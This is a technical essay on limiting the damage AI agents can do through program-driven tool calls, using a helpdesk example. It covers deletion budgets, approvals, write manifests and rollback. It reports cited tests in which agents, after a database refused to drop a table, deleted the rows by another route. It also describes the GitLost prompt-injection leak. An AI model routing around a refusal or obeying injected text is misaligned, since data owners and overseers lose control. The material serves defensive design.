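Keeping one record forever doesn't work either, because an agent that read a customer's data once could never email an outsider again. Kekatos and colleagues show that their logic can express rules that expire. In their examples, which use logs they wrote themselves, an agent may export data if the user consented within the last 24 hours, or carry out an action if someone authorized it within the last eight. Expiry suits permissions, because an old approval may no longer reflect what the user wants. It doesn't suit the "read" state, since a customer's address is still private after 25 hours and the model can still send it if it remains in the conversation.

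The host can return to "clean" once it has discarded everything the data could have reached. At the helpdesk, that means starting a new conversation and a new sandbox for each request, and treating any note a program reads as private data. A new conversation doesn't clear the record for the wall between rival insurers, because the host keeps that record under the person's name.

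## What does a budget on each binding bound, and how is its size set?

A Sapien policy can require that every deleted ticket belongs to a test account, but it has no convenient way to limit how many tickets a program deletes. A budget uses a counter to limit how much one binding may do, and the host refuses any call that would exceed the limit.

### Three kinds of limit

The simplest budget is a total per run, such as 500 deletions, which lets the 300-ticket cleanup finish but stops a faulty loop early. The count resets with each run, so an agent that spreads the work over 24 runs can still delete all 12,000 tickets. At 20 calls a second, each run takes 25 seconds.

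A rate limits how much a binding does over time. A common method is the token bucket, in which the host keeps a store of credits. (Engineers call the credits tokens, but they have nothing to do with a model's text.) The store holds at most b credits and gains r credits an hour until it is full. Each call uses one credit, and the host refuses calls when less than one credit is left. Over any period of T hours,

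calls ≤ b + rT

because the store holds at most b credits when the period starts and gains at most rT during it.

With b = 20 and r = 10 per hour, a program can delete 20 tickets at once and at most 100 in eight hours. A loop without a limit would empty the archive in ten minutes, but the bucket allows only 21 deletions in that time. T can also stand for the time until somebody notices a fault. If staff review the deletions every morning, a faulty program can delete at most 260 tickets between reviews.

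A counter that allows 100 deletions a day and resets at midnight is easier to build, but a program can delete 200 tickets in ten seconds by using one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

A rate limit alone delays bulk copying but doesn't prevent it. At 1,000 `getCustomer` calls a day, an agent can copy the customer record behind each of the 12,000 tickets in twelve days. If it skips customers it has already looked up, it can copy all 4,000 records in four days. To limit the total copied, the host needs a lifetime budget that never refills. If the agent may only ever read 1,000 different customers, it can copy at most a quarter of the customer base. But an agent that serves 20 new customers a day also reaches that limit after 50 days of legitimate work, and then someone has to raise it. Privacy-loss budgets run out in the same way.

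| Limit on `deleteTicket` | Deleting all 12,000 tickets | Deleting the cleanup's 300 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 500 per run | 24 runs | 15 seconds |
| b = 20, r = 10 an hour | 50 days | 28 hours |
| 2,000 in total | impossible | 15 seconds, but only six times |

The host can apply several limits at once and refuse a call that breaks any of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends limiting action rates and cumulative cost, over short bursts and rolling periods.

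### Counting effects instead of calls

Suppose the helpdesk drops its 5,000-character limit on emails so that the agent can send reports. A name, an email address and a postal address take about 100 characters, so a single email of 1.2 million characters can carry a customer record for each of the 12,000 tickets. That email uses only one of the 50 that the budget allows each day. With the old limit, the same data would have taken 240 emails, so only about a fifth of it could have left on the first day.

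The host should therefore charge each call for its effect:

| Binding | Unit charged | A single call that could do great harm |
|---|---|---|
| `deleteTickets(ids)` | tickets | a list of 10,000 ticket numbers |
| `sendEmail` | recipients and characters | a message to a mailing list of 400 people, or one with 12,000 records |
| `refund` | pounds | a refund of £50,000 |
| `exportTickets` | bytes | a file with the whole archive |

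The token-bucket bound still holds if each call uses credits equal to the size of its effect, such as the amount of a refund. The total effect over T hours is then at most b + rT, and no single call can exceed b. Splitting an effect into smaller calls doesn't get around the limit, since ten refunds of £50 use as many credits as one of £500. The bound fails if small effects use no credits. For example, if refunds under £50 are exempt, a program can make 1,000 refunds of £49.

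Measuring budgets by effects can also make a limit on reads practical. The cleanup looks up the owner of every ticket, so a tight limit on `getCustomer` would stop it. But the program only needs to know whether each owner is a test account. If the developer adds `isTestAccount(id)`, which returns yes or no, the host can count those calls little or not at all and keep a small budget for full records.

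Before the host carries out a call, it has to work out how much of the budget the call will use, and it can't rely on the program's own figure. For a function that deletes every ticket matching a filter, the host can count the matching rows first. For an email to a mailing list, it has to look up how many people are on the list. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes that a trusted service set the amount to deduct for each effect, using specifications that the model can't change. If the service can't identify an effect, it deducts the largest amount among the classes that might apply, so unfamiliar actions use up the budget quickly. The amounts are only as good as the specifications. For example, a program could write the customer records to a shared file and email a short link to it, so the host has to count the file against the budget as well.

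Some systems record a call's cost only after the call returns, which is too late to refuse it. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, tested a gateway of this kind between applications and language models. Spending exceeded the limit by the full cost of the call that crossed it, because the gateway could refuse only the next call. The cost limit in *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's bills, also stops only later calls. An overrun of one call may be tolerable when each call costs a few cents. If the helpdesk's host counted emails against the budget only after sending them, the one with 12,000 records would go out in full, and the host would refuse the next.

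### Calls that run at the same time

A program can start all the deletions on a page at once:

```js
await Promise.all(page.tickets.map(t => deleteTicket(t.id)));
```

Suppose the limit is 500 deletions and the program has already deleted 480 tickets when the host receives 100 more calls almost together. If the host reads the counter for all of them before raising it for any, it reads 480 each time and allows all 100, for a total of 580 deletions. A developer can't avoid this by switching off parallel calls, because Anthropic doesn't support that setting for tools that programs call.

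The host can prevent the overrun by testing and raising the counter in one indivisible step, before the deletion:

```sql
UPDATE budgets SET used = used + 1
WHERE binding = 'deleteTicket' AND used + 1 <= 500;
```

The database applies such updates to the same row one after another. The first 20 updates change the row, and the host carries out the deletions. The other 80 change nothing, and the host refuses those calls.

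This is a reservation, since the host charges for the effect before it happens. The runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) reserves the most that a call could use, then charges what the call did use. If the call definitely never started, the runtime releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. When a deletion times out at the helpdesk, the host doesn't know whether the ticket is gone, so it should keep the charge.

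The system in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) first quotes a price for an action, without changing anything, and then reserves that amount for that exact action. It cancels the approval if the budget or the data behind the decision has changed since the quote. This would also help with T-7 and its backup, T-9007, because the approval to delete T-9007 depends on T-7 still existing and would lapse once T-7 was gone.

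### Where the counter lives

Anthropic counts each call a program makes toward the same rate limits as direct calls, so a loop that makes 12,000 deletions counts as 12,000 calls. But its documentation for programmatic calling doesn't describe a separate limit that a developer could set for one tool, so the helpdesk has to count deletions itself.

If the counter is in the sandbox, the program can change it. A counter in the memory of one run resets when the next run starts, and a counter tied to a conversation resets when someone opens a new conversation. The caller field in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products identifies one program, so it works for a per-run total but not a longer one. A rate or lifetime total belongs in the host's own database, where it survives restarts.

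The host also has to decide who shares a count. For deletions, the simplest choice is to keep one count for the ticket table, whoever the agent works for. Otherwise two colleagues, or two agents, can each delete a full allowance from the same 12,000 tickets. But with a shared count, one faulty program can use up everyone's allowance. The host can handle this by counting each deletion against two limits, a small one for the request and a larger one for the table.

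Other bindings may have the same effect as the budgeted one. If the helpdesk adds `mergeTickets(a, b)`, which copies b into a and then deletes b, a program that has used up its `deleteTicket` budget can keep deleting tickets by merging them. Both bindings should share one budget.

An agent can unintentionally multiply its budget by starting helper agents. If each of ten helpers gets its own limit of 500 deletions, together they can delete 5,000 tickets. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent's, so they can't both use it. An earlier version accepted negative allowances, so an agent with 100 calls left could have given a helper minus 50 and kept 150 for itself. The next version fixed this. Splitting can also waste part of a budget. If an agent splits 500 deletions evenly among ten helpers, a helper that has used its 50 must stop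 even if the other nine have barely started.

In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a helper instead inherits the amount that the agents above it have already used, and can only add to it. The paper proves that a helper can never do more damage than the remaining budget of the agent that started it allowed. The proof considers a single chain of helpers. If an agent starts two helpers side by side and each keeps its own copy of the count, each can use the whole remaining budget. *Agent libOS* avoids this by counting every action against the budgets of the acting process and all the processes above it.

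### Limits from before AI agents

Engineers added similar limits to their tools after automation, or a person using it, destroyed too much at once.

On 28 February 2017, Amazon's storage service S3 was disrupted for a little over four hours in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorized employee following an established procedure mistyped an input to a command meant to remove a few servers, and the command removed many more. Two subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

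A new session can't reset that minimum, because it depends on what remains. At the helpdesk, a minimum of 11,000 closed tickets would allow a total of 1,000 deletions now, however many agents make them. Staff close about 40 tickets a day, so it would allow about 40 more deletions each day.

*Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes an accident with Diskerase, a process that wipes the disks of retired machines. Engineers testing the automation that shuts down server sites submitted two requests in a row for the same site. On the second request, the automation received an empty list of machines and passed it as a filter to the machine database, where an empty filter matched every machine. The automation then wiped all the small sites of that kind worldwide in less than an hour. Large sites took over the traffic, and most of the lost capacity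 was back within three days. The helpdesk program makes the same mistake when its list of test accounts is empty.

*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (2018), by the Google engineers Perot and Schulman, gives a shorter account of what seems to be the same accident. It also describes another, in which a script began to match every load balancer (a device that spreads traffic over many servers) as retired because the underlying data had changed. The accidents had unrelated causes but passed through the same kind of request, and Perot and Schulman conclude that putting safeguards around the automation is easier than fixing every program that uses it. Google's automation therefore requests approval from a central service before it acts on a machine. The service records each approval and applies limits, such as sending at most 1 percent of a datacenter's load balancers per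 hour to be decommissioned. It can also stop approving an action if recent approvals led to breakages.

The same reasoning applies to the helpdesk's faulty loops, where an ignored argument, an empty filter, a reversed condition and a careless error handler all lead to calls to `deleteTicket`. A budget also helps when the host's own check relies on bad data. Google reports that automation once took an unused first disk to mean that a machine stored nothing, and wiped a database of several petabytes whose machines left that disk unused on purpose. Live copies elsewhere saved the data. If someone at the helpdesk wrongly marks thousands of real accounts as test accounts, the check on each ticket's owner will pass every deletion, and only the budget will stop the program.

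MySQL, a widely used database, has an older and narrower safeguard. People sometimes emptied a table by accident because they left out the condition specifying which rows to delete. Percona, a database company, traces the remedy, safe-updates mode, to version 3.23.11. According to the MySQL manual, the mode rejects an update or deletion unless its condition uses an indexed column or the command sets a maximum number of rows. It also limits query results to 1,000 rows by default and rejects queries that would examine more than a million combinations of rows.

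Safe-updates mode checks each command separately, so a program can delete 1,000 rows at a time until the table is empty. A condition such as `id > 0` can also satisfy the rule while matching every row. The settings are per session, so an agent that can send its own SQL commands could switch them off.

### Setting the size from logs

A budget has to be large enough for legitimate work and small enough that the company can recover if a program uses all of it. The company can check the host's log to see how much of the budget legitimate work requires.

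The helpdesk can start by counting the tickets each past request deleted, across all the programs that served it. It should leave out runs that staff know went wrong, because including them makes the budget larger. Then, for each possible budget, it counts how many of the remaining requests would have exceeded that budget. Say the log covers five months and contains 400 requests that deleted tickets, or 80 a month. Five of these were the monthly cleanups, the largest of which deleted 310 tickets. One other request removed the 1,900 tickets of a discontinued product. Staff can rebuild 20 tickets a day.

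| Budget per request | Past requests over it | False stops a month | Days to rebuild a full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 (15%) | 12 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 20 (5%) | 4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 8 (2%) | 1.6 | 5 |
| 350 | 1 (0.25%) | 0.2 | 17.5 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A budget of 350 looks reasonable. It would have caused one false stop in five months, on the 1,900-ticket job. But 400 requests are too few to estimate such a low rate precisely. If the next request comes from the same mix as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 401 by size. The chance that it exceeds the second-largest past request, 310 tickets, is then 2 in 401, or about 0.5 percent. The chance that it exceeds 350 is no higher, so the helpdesk should expect up to one false stop every two and a half months.

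A separate budget for cleanups can do better. Of the eight requests that deleted more than 100 tickets, five were cleanups. With a budget of 350 for cleanups and 100 for everything else, the budgets would have stopped three of the 400 requests, and a fault in most requests would delete at most 100 tickets. When every case has two copies, the smaller budget also cuts the expected number of cases lost to random deletions from about five to 0.4. The team lead must tell the host that a request is a cleanup, for example through a menu, because a prompt injection could make the model declare one falsely.

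For the 1,900-ticket job, the lead can ask for a temporary increase. Google's service allows these exceptions, caps how long they can last, and ends each one automatically, so nobody has to remember to restore the old limit.

The helpdesk can size a token bucket by replaying the log with the recorded times and counting the refusals for different values of b and r. It should then test the chosen values on the log from a later month that it didn't use to set them. Once a budget is in force, the log no longer shows how many deletions a stopped request needed, so the host should also record how many tickets the program had left to delete. Otherwise the helpdesk will underestimate honest use when it next revises the limit.

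A limit set without logs can be slightly too small. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that limits how many distinct facts an agent draws from a database. In one test, a conservative formula set the limit in advance at 1,450,000 facts. An ordinary reporting job of 28 queries needed 1,476,433, or 1.82 percent more, so the gateway refused one query. It refused five others for breaking unrelated rules. One job is too few to tell how often this would happen.

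Limits made for direct tool calls don't carry over to programs either. *Persistent Billable State* uses presets that stop a session after 10, 15 or 30 calls in total. Even the loosest would stop the cleanup after one page of tickets and the first 29 customers. Research on agent budgets in 2025 and 2026 mostly measured the cost of running the models. No study from those years seems to have measured how often a limit on deletions or emails stops legitimate programs written by agents, so a company has to rely on its own logs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that quotas need careful tuning and can reduce the quality of an agent's work. It lists coordinating quotas across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem.

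### What a program should do when the host refuses

A program that hits an ordinary rate limit should wait and try again, because that limit protects a busy server. InfoQ (2025) reports that Netflix's system for bulk deletions retries failed operations this way, waiting longer each time. But a budget on deletions exists because the program may be wrong. A faulty loop that retries until it succeeds uses each new credit as it arrives, and empties the archive in fifty days without anyone reconsidering the deletions.

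The program should stop at the first refusal and return what it has done:

```js
const r = await deleteTicket(t.id);
if (r.refused) return { removed, stoppedAt: t.id, reason: r.refused };
```

The model can then tell the team lead that the job is incomplete. Since the model might not do this, the host should also close the binding for the rest of the request after the first refusal, so that retries can't succeed. The host can also notify a person, who decides whether to allow more. Similarly, Google's tools for setting up server clusters stopped and notified the user when a repair failed several times.

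The host should also refuse the call immediately instead of holding it until a credit is available. At ten credits an hour, a new credit takes six minutes. In Anthropic's product, a waiting call fails after about four minutes, and Claude typically tries it again. If the host later runs both the held call and the retry, it may send the same email twice.

Agents may look for another route after a refusal. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to free up space in a database but had no permission to empty or remove whole tables. In 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the database refused such a command, and the agent then deleted rows from the same table with an ordinary delete command. These counts include any trial in which at least one row was deleted, so they don't show that the agents emptied the tables. The second command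 worked because the permissions blocked the first command but not other ways of deleting the same data. *SHE* (2026), a system for improving agents' safety rules, tells the agent not to retry a blocked action through another tool or route. This instruction may help, but the model can ignore it, whereas a budget shared by all deleting functions doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

Stopping partway can itself do damage. If a program is refunding 800 customers for the same fault and runs out of budget after 500, the other 300 have a fair complaint. The host can avoid this by offering a function that reserves the budget for a whole job:

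```js
const ids = tickets.filter(t => owners[t.customerId].isTest).map(t => t.id);
await reserve("deleteTicket", ids.length);   // fails here if the job is too large
for (const id of ids) await deleteTicket(id);
```

With the condition reversed, this program would try to reserve 11,700 deletions, and the host would refuse before the program deleted anything. The host can make programs use the function by allowing only a few deletions without a reservation.

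### One record is enough

With a budget of 350, a faulty program that deletes tickets at random has about a 3 percent chance of deleting any particular one of the 12,000. But an attacker who wants to delete a specific ticket can choose it, so a budget of one is enough. Many faulty loops aren't random either. A loop that starts with the oldest ticket will always delete the 350 oldest.

The host can give an important ticket a weight greater than b, so that no call can delete it. This works only if someone has marked the ticket in advance, and often nobody knows that a ticket is important until it has been deleted. If the ticket is marked, the host could refuse the deletion without a budget, as it does for tickets the legal department has marked for retention.

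Some harms don't grow with the number of records. If a customer is hiding from a violent former partner, one email containing their address is enough to endanger them, and a helpdesk that writes to customers and couriers can't set its email budget to zero.

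## Which calls should stay out of programs, and what should a person approve?

The helpdesk can prevent an email from giving away a hidden customer's address by keeping `sendEmail` out of programs or by having a person approve each email. Both measures slow the work down, so the developer has to choose which bindings to give a program and which calls need a person's approval. A budget can't replace these measures here, because a single email is enough to reveal the address.

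### Dividing the bindings

The most cautious choice is a program that can only read. It can call `listTickets` and `getCustomer` to find the tickets from test accounts and return their numbers, and the model then deletes those tickets with direct calls. A reversed condition would still produce the wrong list, but the model and the host receive the list before any ticket is deleted, and 11,700 ticket numbers are hard to miss when the lead expected a few hundred.

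A developer can also put the reads and the writes in separate programs. The first program returns the 300 ticket numbers. The second can call only `deleteTicket` and has those numbers written into its code, so the host can count them before the program starts, and an ignored filter or a cursor that wraps around can't add to them.

Splitting an agent's work into phases, each with its own permitted actions, prevents unauthorized writes only if the host also enforces a condition on the writes themselves. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested agents that had to log a successful verification before changing anything. Unauthorized writes were 4.4 percent with phases and 4.3 percent without them, while phases cut task success from 46 to 20 percent. When a single rule refused every write before verification, none of 467 writes came too early, and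 task success was 49 percent. The test used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The last option is never to give the same program both a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends data out. A program that can call `getCustomer` then can't email anyone, and a program that can call `sendEmail` has only the data the model wrote into it. Like a sequence rule, this rule has to cover the whole conversation, not just one program.

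| What one program may hold | What the cleanup then takes | A harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| reads only | one program and 301 direct calls | returning every customer record to the model |
| reads or writes, but not both | two programs | deleting from a wrong list that nobody checked |
| customer reads or email, but not both | one program and one direct email | mass deletion |

### OpenAI's advice on writes

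OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for writes and for actions that need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". Its settings have the same default. If a developer doesn't list the permitted callers for a tool, the model can only call it directly, so programs can call a write tool only if the developer allows it. OpenAI also tells developers to require approval in their own application before high-impact actions, whether the model calls the tool directly or through a program.

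OpenAI doesn't explain the phrase further, but the helpdesk example shows the difference. In a direct call, the model writes `deleteTicket("T-88")`, and a person who approves it has agreed to delete T-88. In a program, the model writes `deleteTicket(t.id)`, and the person is approving the deletion of tickets that nobody has listed yet.

OpenAI publishes no figure for how much efficiency developers lose by keeping calls out of programs, and advises them to measure both approaches on their own tasks. The loss is small for the cleanup, because 12,120 of its 12,421 calls are reads and can stay in the program. If a direct call takes 40 tokens, making the other 301 calls directly takes about 12,000 tokens. Reading the customer records through direct calls would have taken 2.4 million tokens for the records alone.

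For the old archive the proportions are reversed, and the program makes 120 reads and 12,000 deletions. Writing those deletions as direct calls takes 480,000 tokens. A model that starts dropping calls at around 70 per step would need more than 170 steps.

The host can avoid this by accepting a list of IDs from the program without deleting anything yet. The program calls `proposeDeletion(ids)` and gets back a short reference, P-1. The model then makes one direct call, `commitDeletion("P-1")`. The write is still a direct call with a clear boundary, and the host has the whole list before anything is deleted. Somebody then has to decide whether P-1 should go ahead.

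### Twelve thousand questions

Cloudflare allows writes inside programs and can require a person to approve each one. In its example, the developer marks a function with `requiresApproval: true`. When the program calls that function, the runtime records the call as pending and stops that run, so the program gets no provisional result to continue with. The application can show a person the function's name and arguments.

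If the person approves, the runtime replays the run from Cloudflare's log, executes the approved call, and continues until the program ends or reaches another call that needs approval. No sandbox has to wait for the answer, so the person can reply the next day.

Cloudflare advises making calls one at a time in any program that might pause. Calls that start together can reach the host in a different order on the next pass, and the runtime then ends the run with an error.

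Now take the loop that deletes the archive. It pauses 12,000 times. Before each deletion, the runtime replays all the earlier ones, for a total of

0 + 1 + 2 + … + 11,999 = 71,994,000

replayed deletions. A computer might cope with that. The team lead, at ten seconds a question, would need 33 hours.

The user probably wouldn't read most of the permission prompts. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93 percent of them and paid less attention to each prompt the more they saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August, puts the share approved at 97 percent.

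Testing whether people catch dangerous commands is a better measure of how carefully they review than their approval rate, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. According to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data, human testers caught a dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time (143 of 1,053). They blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89 percent of the same commands.

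If the lead approves the first 50 deletions in a loop, she will probably approve the rest for the same reason, because the questions all look alike. If each question instead gave her a separate 5 percent chance of noticing a mistake, she would stop a loop that deletes only wrong tickets after about 20 deletions, which would be a decent safeguard. But if a single wrong ticket comes up late in a long run of correct ones, a 5 percent catch rate means she will miss it about 95 times in 100.

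Anthropic also found that experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new users, and interrupt the agent more often when it goes wrong. This way of supervising may suit an agent that acts every few seconds, but a program that deletes 20 tickets a second leaves little time to interrupt.

It helps to ask for approval less often. Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent by running it in a sandbox that allows writes within the project folder and blocks the network by default. At the helpdesk, asking about each call separately suits rare, high-stakes calls, such as an email to a new address. For the archive, she needs one question that covers the whole job.

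### The calls, the program or the total effect

One approval question could show the lead the program's code. The archive loop has five lines, and she could read them in a minute. But the code doesn't show her the data, and some faulty code looks correct. For example, `listTickets("closed", page.next, { account: "test" })` seems to list only tickets from test accounts. To notice the fault, she would have to know that the function ignores its third argument.

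In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide whether an agent's shell commands could go ahead. In each of 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly destroys a file, such as a deployment tool that also overwrites source code. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the approver received | Tasks that ended in harm (%) | Safe twins blocked (%) |
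|---|---|---|
| the dialogue and the command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| plus the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Predictions reduced harm as much as observation did, but the approver kept blocking harmless commands because predictions left it unsure. The approver wasn't a person, and a shell command can hide more code than a program that calls bindings. The comparison still applies to the team lead, because a program's effects depend on its data, which she hasn't seen either.

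Some systems show people a plan. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for running equipment such as particle accelerators, generates a complete plan before any tool call, and operators can edit or reject its steps. People seem to take plans more seriously than single prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans, though some of those plans may have been poor. But a plan for the archive would have a step such as "delete each closed ticket", and the lead would learn no more from that step than from the loop.

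The third possibility is a manifest, a summary of everything the program is about to change, which the host compiles before it changes anything. Suppose the program took its list from a report saved last week. The host looks up every ticket on the list and shows the lead:

```text
Delete  12,000 tickets
        60 are open (their customers reopened them this week)
        300 belong to test accounts, 11,700 to customers
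Email   1 message, to lead@helpdesk.example
```

She can see that 60 tickets are open and refuse without reading any code. A random sample of 20 tickets would be a poor substitute for that count, because it would include an open one only about 10 percent of the time.

| Fault | Each call | Program text | Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| reversed condition | looks normal | visible to a careful reader | shows 11,700 customers' tickets |
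| filter that the function ignores | looks normal | looks correct | shows 11,700 customers' tickets |
| both copies of each ticket deleted | looks normal | easy to miss | visible if the host counts tickets left without a copy |
| one customer wrongly marked as a test account | looks normal | invisible | hidden among the 300 |

The host has to compile the manifest from its own records. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested asking the model to list all its intended writes before making them. On 115 tasks, this lowered the share of tasks with unwanted side effects by 5 to 11 percentage points across three models, but the reduction was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Telling the models to stop and ask before writing to outside systems or unnamed targets lowered the share by 13 to 17 points, but also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 points. Both instructions were only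 in the prompt, and no software enforced them.

### Collecting writes and then committing them

To build a manifest, the host has to run the program without letting its writes take effect. Reads return real data, but `deleteTicket` and `sendEmail` only add an entry to a list. When the program ends, the host checks the whole list against its rules and budgets, shows the lead the manifest, and carries out the writes if the lead approves. The host can instead ask for approval only when a job is above a size limit.

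Later reads in the same program must reflect the collected writes. If a program deletes T-7 and then checks whether its backup, T-9007, still has an original, the host must return false, or the program will delete both.

GitHub uses this method for its Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an agent can read from GitHub while it runs, but its updates go into a buffer. After the agent exits, fixed checks limit which kinds of update may pass and how many, such as at most three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links.

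Collecting the writes doesn't prevent every leak. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes an attack called GitLost, which the firm Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. A public issue steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post a public comment. A check on types and counts would allow the comment, because a single comment is an ordinary update. The workflow needed the third split, which keeps private reads separate from public outputs.

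*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) records which results each write came from, and checks the writes and their sources together before committing. In tests on 45 risky workflows, the harmful effect went through in all 45 without a defense. Defenses modeled on existing tools stopped 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a cleanup command stayed within its permitted folder, but its combined deletions exceeded a limit, so Cordon discarded them.

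The perfect score is unsurprising because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks. Cordon didn't lower agents' scores on ordinary tasks. They scored 90.0 percent with it and 87.5 percent without it on τ-bench, and 100 percent either way on a set of command-line tasks.

### When the data changes before the commit

The lead may take an hour to answer, and in that hour customers can reopen tickets on the list. If the host commits the list as it stands, it deletes tickets that nobody approved deleting in their new state. The host can prevent this by storing a version number with each ticket on the list, and deleting only the tickets whose version hasn't changed:

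```sql
DELETE FROM tickets t USING proposed p
WHERE p.batch = 'P-1' AND t.id = p.id AND t.version = p.version;
```

If some tickets have changed, the host could cancel the whole job, but large jobs would then often be cancelled. Suppose customers reopen 24 of the 12,000 tickets a day, an average of one an hour. The chance that at least one changes during the lead's hour is then about 63 percent. For a job of 300 tickets, it is 2.5 percent. Skipping the changed tickets and reporting them works better for deletions, because each deletion makes sense without the others. Skipping part of a transfer between two accounts would be wrong, because money could leave one account without reaching the other.

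*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to the current state of the data and to a single execution. In the paper's example, an application approves paying an invoice, and someone then blocks the vendor. The approval lapses, although the payment request hasn't changed.

EffectMatch also checks what the write changed, because a database can react to one change by making others, such as adding a notification whenever an invoice is paid. EffectMatch runs the write in a transaction, which the database can still cancel, and compares all the resulting changes with the approved ones. If there is an extra notification, it cancels the transaction and blocks the steps that depend on the write. At the helpdesk, this would stop a cleanup whose 300 deletions also queued 300 emails to customers, provided that the queue is a table the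 system watches.

In tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every clean run through and stopped every incorrect commit that Zhang and colleagues planted. For 12 business tasks, they worked out the approved result from the request and the starting data alone, and the system rejected all 39 combinations of task and fault. The method depends on someone specifying the right result beforehand. Before she sees the manifest, the lead could do a simple version of this by telling the host to expect about 300 tickets, all from test accounts.

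### What remains when a run stops halfway

Without collected writes, a run can stop after some of its changes have taken effect. Suppose the archive loop asks about each deletion, and the lead rejects question 5,001. In Cloudflare's runtime the rejection ends the run, but the 5,000 earlier deletions stand. Undoing them is a separate operation, called rollback, and works only if the developer has written a reversal for the function:

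```ts
deleteTicket: {
  requiresApproval: true,
  execute: async ({ id }) => { await db.hide(id); return { id }; },
  revert: async (_input, { id }) => { await db.unhide(id); },
}
```

Here the host hides the ticket instead of erasing it, so that it can still restore the ticket. Another job can erase tickets that have been hidden for a month.

Rollback goes through the log in reverse order, because later actions can depend on earlier ones. If a program copied T-7's messages into T-9 and then deleted T-7, the host should restore T-7 before it removes the messages from T-9. Calls without a reversal stay in effect. If one reversal fails, the runtime continues with the rest and reports the failure at the end. It marks the run as rolled back if it has reversed at least one call, so a run with that status could still have 4,999 of its 5,000 deletions in place.

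Cloudflare describes rollback as "compensation, not database transaction isolation". A database can cancel a transaction before anyone else sees the changes, whereas compensation is a new action, taken after other people may have seen the old one and reacted to it. Suppose a program changes C-81's address from Leeds to York by mistake, and she corrects it to Hull, where she has just moved. If the host then rolls the program back, it overwrites Hull with Leeds. To avoid this, the host has to check that the address is still York before restoring Leeds.

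The idea of pairing each step of a long job with a compensating step comes from sagas, a database technique from 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies it to agents, where the system has to find the tool that reverses each call and the inputs that tool needs. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs and outputs for this purpose and uses a record of dependencies to order the reversals. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's entire task as one unit. The system keeps the task's effects only if they pass validation, and otherwise rolls them back or compensates for them. *POLAR* (2026) criticizes such designs because people can inspect how an action would be reversed only after it has happened. A manifest could show this beforehand, with a line such as "12,000 deletions, reversible for 30 days; 1 email, not reversible".

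Few studies test undo. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on five failed jobs, with 15 trials in all. It restored the files in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue in every trial. Resetting the folder with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could not continue in any trial. Adding Git's clean-up command let the agent continue in 12 of the 15. All of the changes were to local files, which are the easiest to restore.

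Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether the harm could be repaired, it was permanent in 40 percent. Their system holds file changes until the user commits them. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's review.

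In the test by Wu and colleagues, however, the same system left harm in 35.3 percent of the tasks with hidden damage, because the agent itself had to notice and undo the damage. On another set of tasks, it did slightly worse than no approval (21.2 against 19.7 percent). They attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a sent email can't be reversed, and that even reversible actions are hard to undo when several agents change the same data at once. The host should therefore commit the deletions first, in one database transaction, and send the emails last. The emails can't be part of the transaction, so a mail server can still fail after 2,500 of 4,000. The host then has to send the rest, with a unique key on each email so that nobody gets it twice. If the server accepted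 an email but its reply got lost, Cordon doesn't resend the email without evidence that the first attempt failed.

The host also can't undo a read. Reads happen while the host is still collecting writes, so the program may have read all 4,000 customer records by the time the lead rejects a manifest. If the program returned them, they stay in the model's context even after she rejects it.
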